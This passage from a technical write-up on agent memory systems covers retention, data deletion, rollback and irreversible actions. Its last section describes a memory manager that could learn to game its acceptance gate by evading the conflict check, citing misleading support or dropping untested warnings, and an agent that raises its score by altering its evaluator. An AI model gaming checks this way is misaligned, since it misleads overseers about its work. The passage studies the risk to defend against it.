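Storage at this scale is cheap, and the history doesn't take up space in the prompt, so many teams could keep all of it. A team that needs a strict limit could keep only the episodes that current entries cite. With at most three citations per entry, these would take up no more than $200 \times 3 \times 200$ KB, or 120 MB. But the agents could then no longer search the deleted episodes for lessons they had missed, and older snapshots would lose their evidence.

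Another option is to keep everything for a fixed period, such as 90 days. This bounds the history if the amount of work per day is also bounded, but nobody can fully investigate or undo older changes. L3M has a similar limit, because Git's routine cleanup eventually removes the file contents that L3M saves for undoing edits.

### Deleting someone's data

A customer may ask a company to delete a conversation. Ding and colleagues point out that if the conversation is in an append-only log, deleting it breaks the log's rule against changes. L3M keeps an agent's Log even after its operators have retired the agent and removed its inbox and memory files.

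Deleting the episode isn't enough either, since its content may survive in summaries, embeddings, cached prompts and shared notes. Provenance helps find these copies. Suppose the customer's conversation covers three episodes, and five entries cite them. Two have no other source, so the system deletes them. It rewrites the other three from their remaining sources, then removes the same material from the old snapshots.

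The log can record that someone deleted entry 88 on a certain date without keeping the entry's contents. This requires storing personal text in separate files from the start, with only references to them in the log. The system must also keep a list of deletions and apply it after every rollback. Otherwise, restoring last month's snapshot from a backup could bring back the customer's data.

This still leaves a gap in the audit trail, because an auditor can see that an entry existed and which sessions used it but can no longer check whether it was accurate. A company has to decide in advance which records it may delete and which it must keep.

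### Actions that a rollback can't reverse

Restoring the memory affects only the agent's future actions. If the agent has already read the false note about skipping the API tests and released broken software to customers, removing the note doesn't repair the damage. The log can show which sessions had the note in the prompt, but not whether the note affected what the agent did in them.

Su and colleagues exclude external effects from ChronoMem's scope. L3M can restore local files that its tools edited, but it can't recall a web request or code already sent to another server. It therefore sorts tools by whether their effects can be undone. By default, it sends a call for review if the call's effects can't be undone and no permission has limited its reach in advance. A memory system could add a rule that an agent may not use newly accepted entries to justify irreversible actions until a trial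 period of use has passed.

Rollback can cause new damage. After a restore, an agent may resend a payment request in slightly different words, so the payment service doesn't recognise it as a duplicate. Ding and colleagues recommend recording irreversible effects and reusing the recorded result instead of repeating the request. That record must be stored outside the memory that a rollback restores, or the rollback will erase it.

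### A memory manager that learns to pass

The loop becomes harder to trust if the model that proposes changes also learns from the gate's decisions. A manager rewarded for accepted changes could learn to write better notes, but it could also learn which phrases the conflict check misses, or how to cite real lines that only seem to support a claim. Eisenach and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents that improve their own software. An agent that can change the evaluator can raise its score without improving anything, so they recommend that someone else control the evaluation.

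In the memory loop, the manager should have no access to the test tasks, the acceptance rules or the log. This prevents direct tampering, but each acceptance or refusal still reveals something about the tasks and rules. With enough attempts, a useless edit can also pass by luck.

Ding and colleagues describe a gate based on betting that limits how often an edit passes by this kind of luck. In a simple version, the gate starts with a stake of 1. Each time the old and new memories get different results on a fresh task, it multiplies the stake by 1.5 if the new memory succeeded and by 0.5 if the old one did. It accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20. If the edit makes no difference, the old and new memories are equally likely to be the one that succeeded, so the expected stake stays at 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the test continues.

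That limit applies to one edit. To keep the chance of accepting any of 20 useless edits below 5%, the stake would have to reach 400 for each edit. The gate would then reject many small improvements, because it requires evidence that an edit helps, while the 370-task test checks only for evidence of harm.

The betting gate also can't catch problems the tasks never test for. If no task involves the production database, a manager can learn to drop warnings about it and still pass without cheating. Developers can reduce this risk by freezing the manager while it is in use, so it doesn't learn from refusals, and by changing the tests before training it again. They can also have a person read a random sample of accepted changes, along with the episodes those changes cite, and keep the results out of the manager's training.
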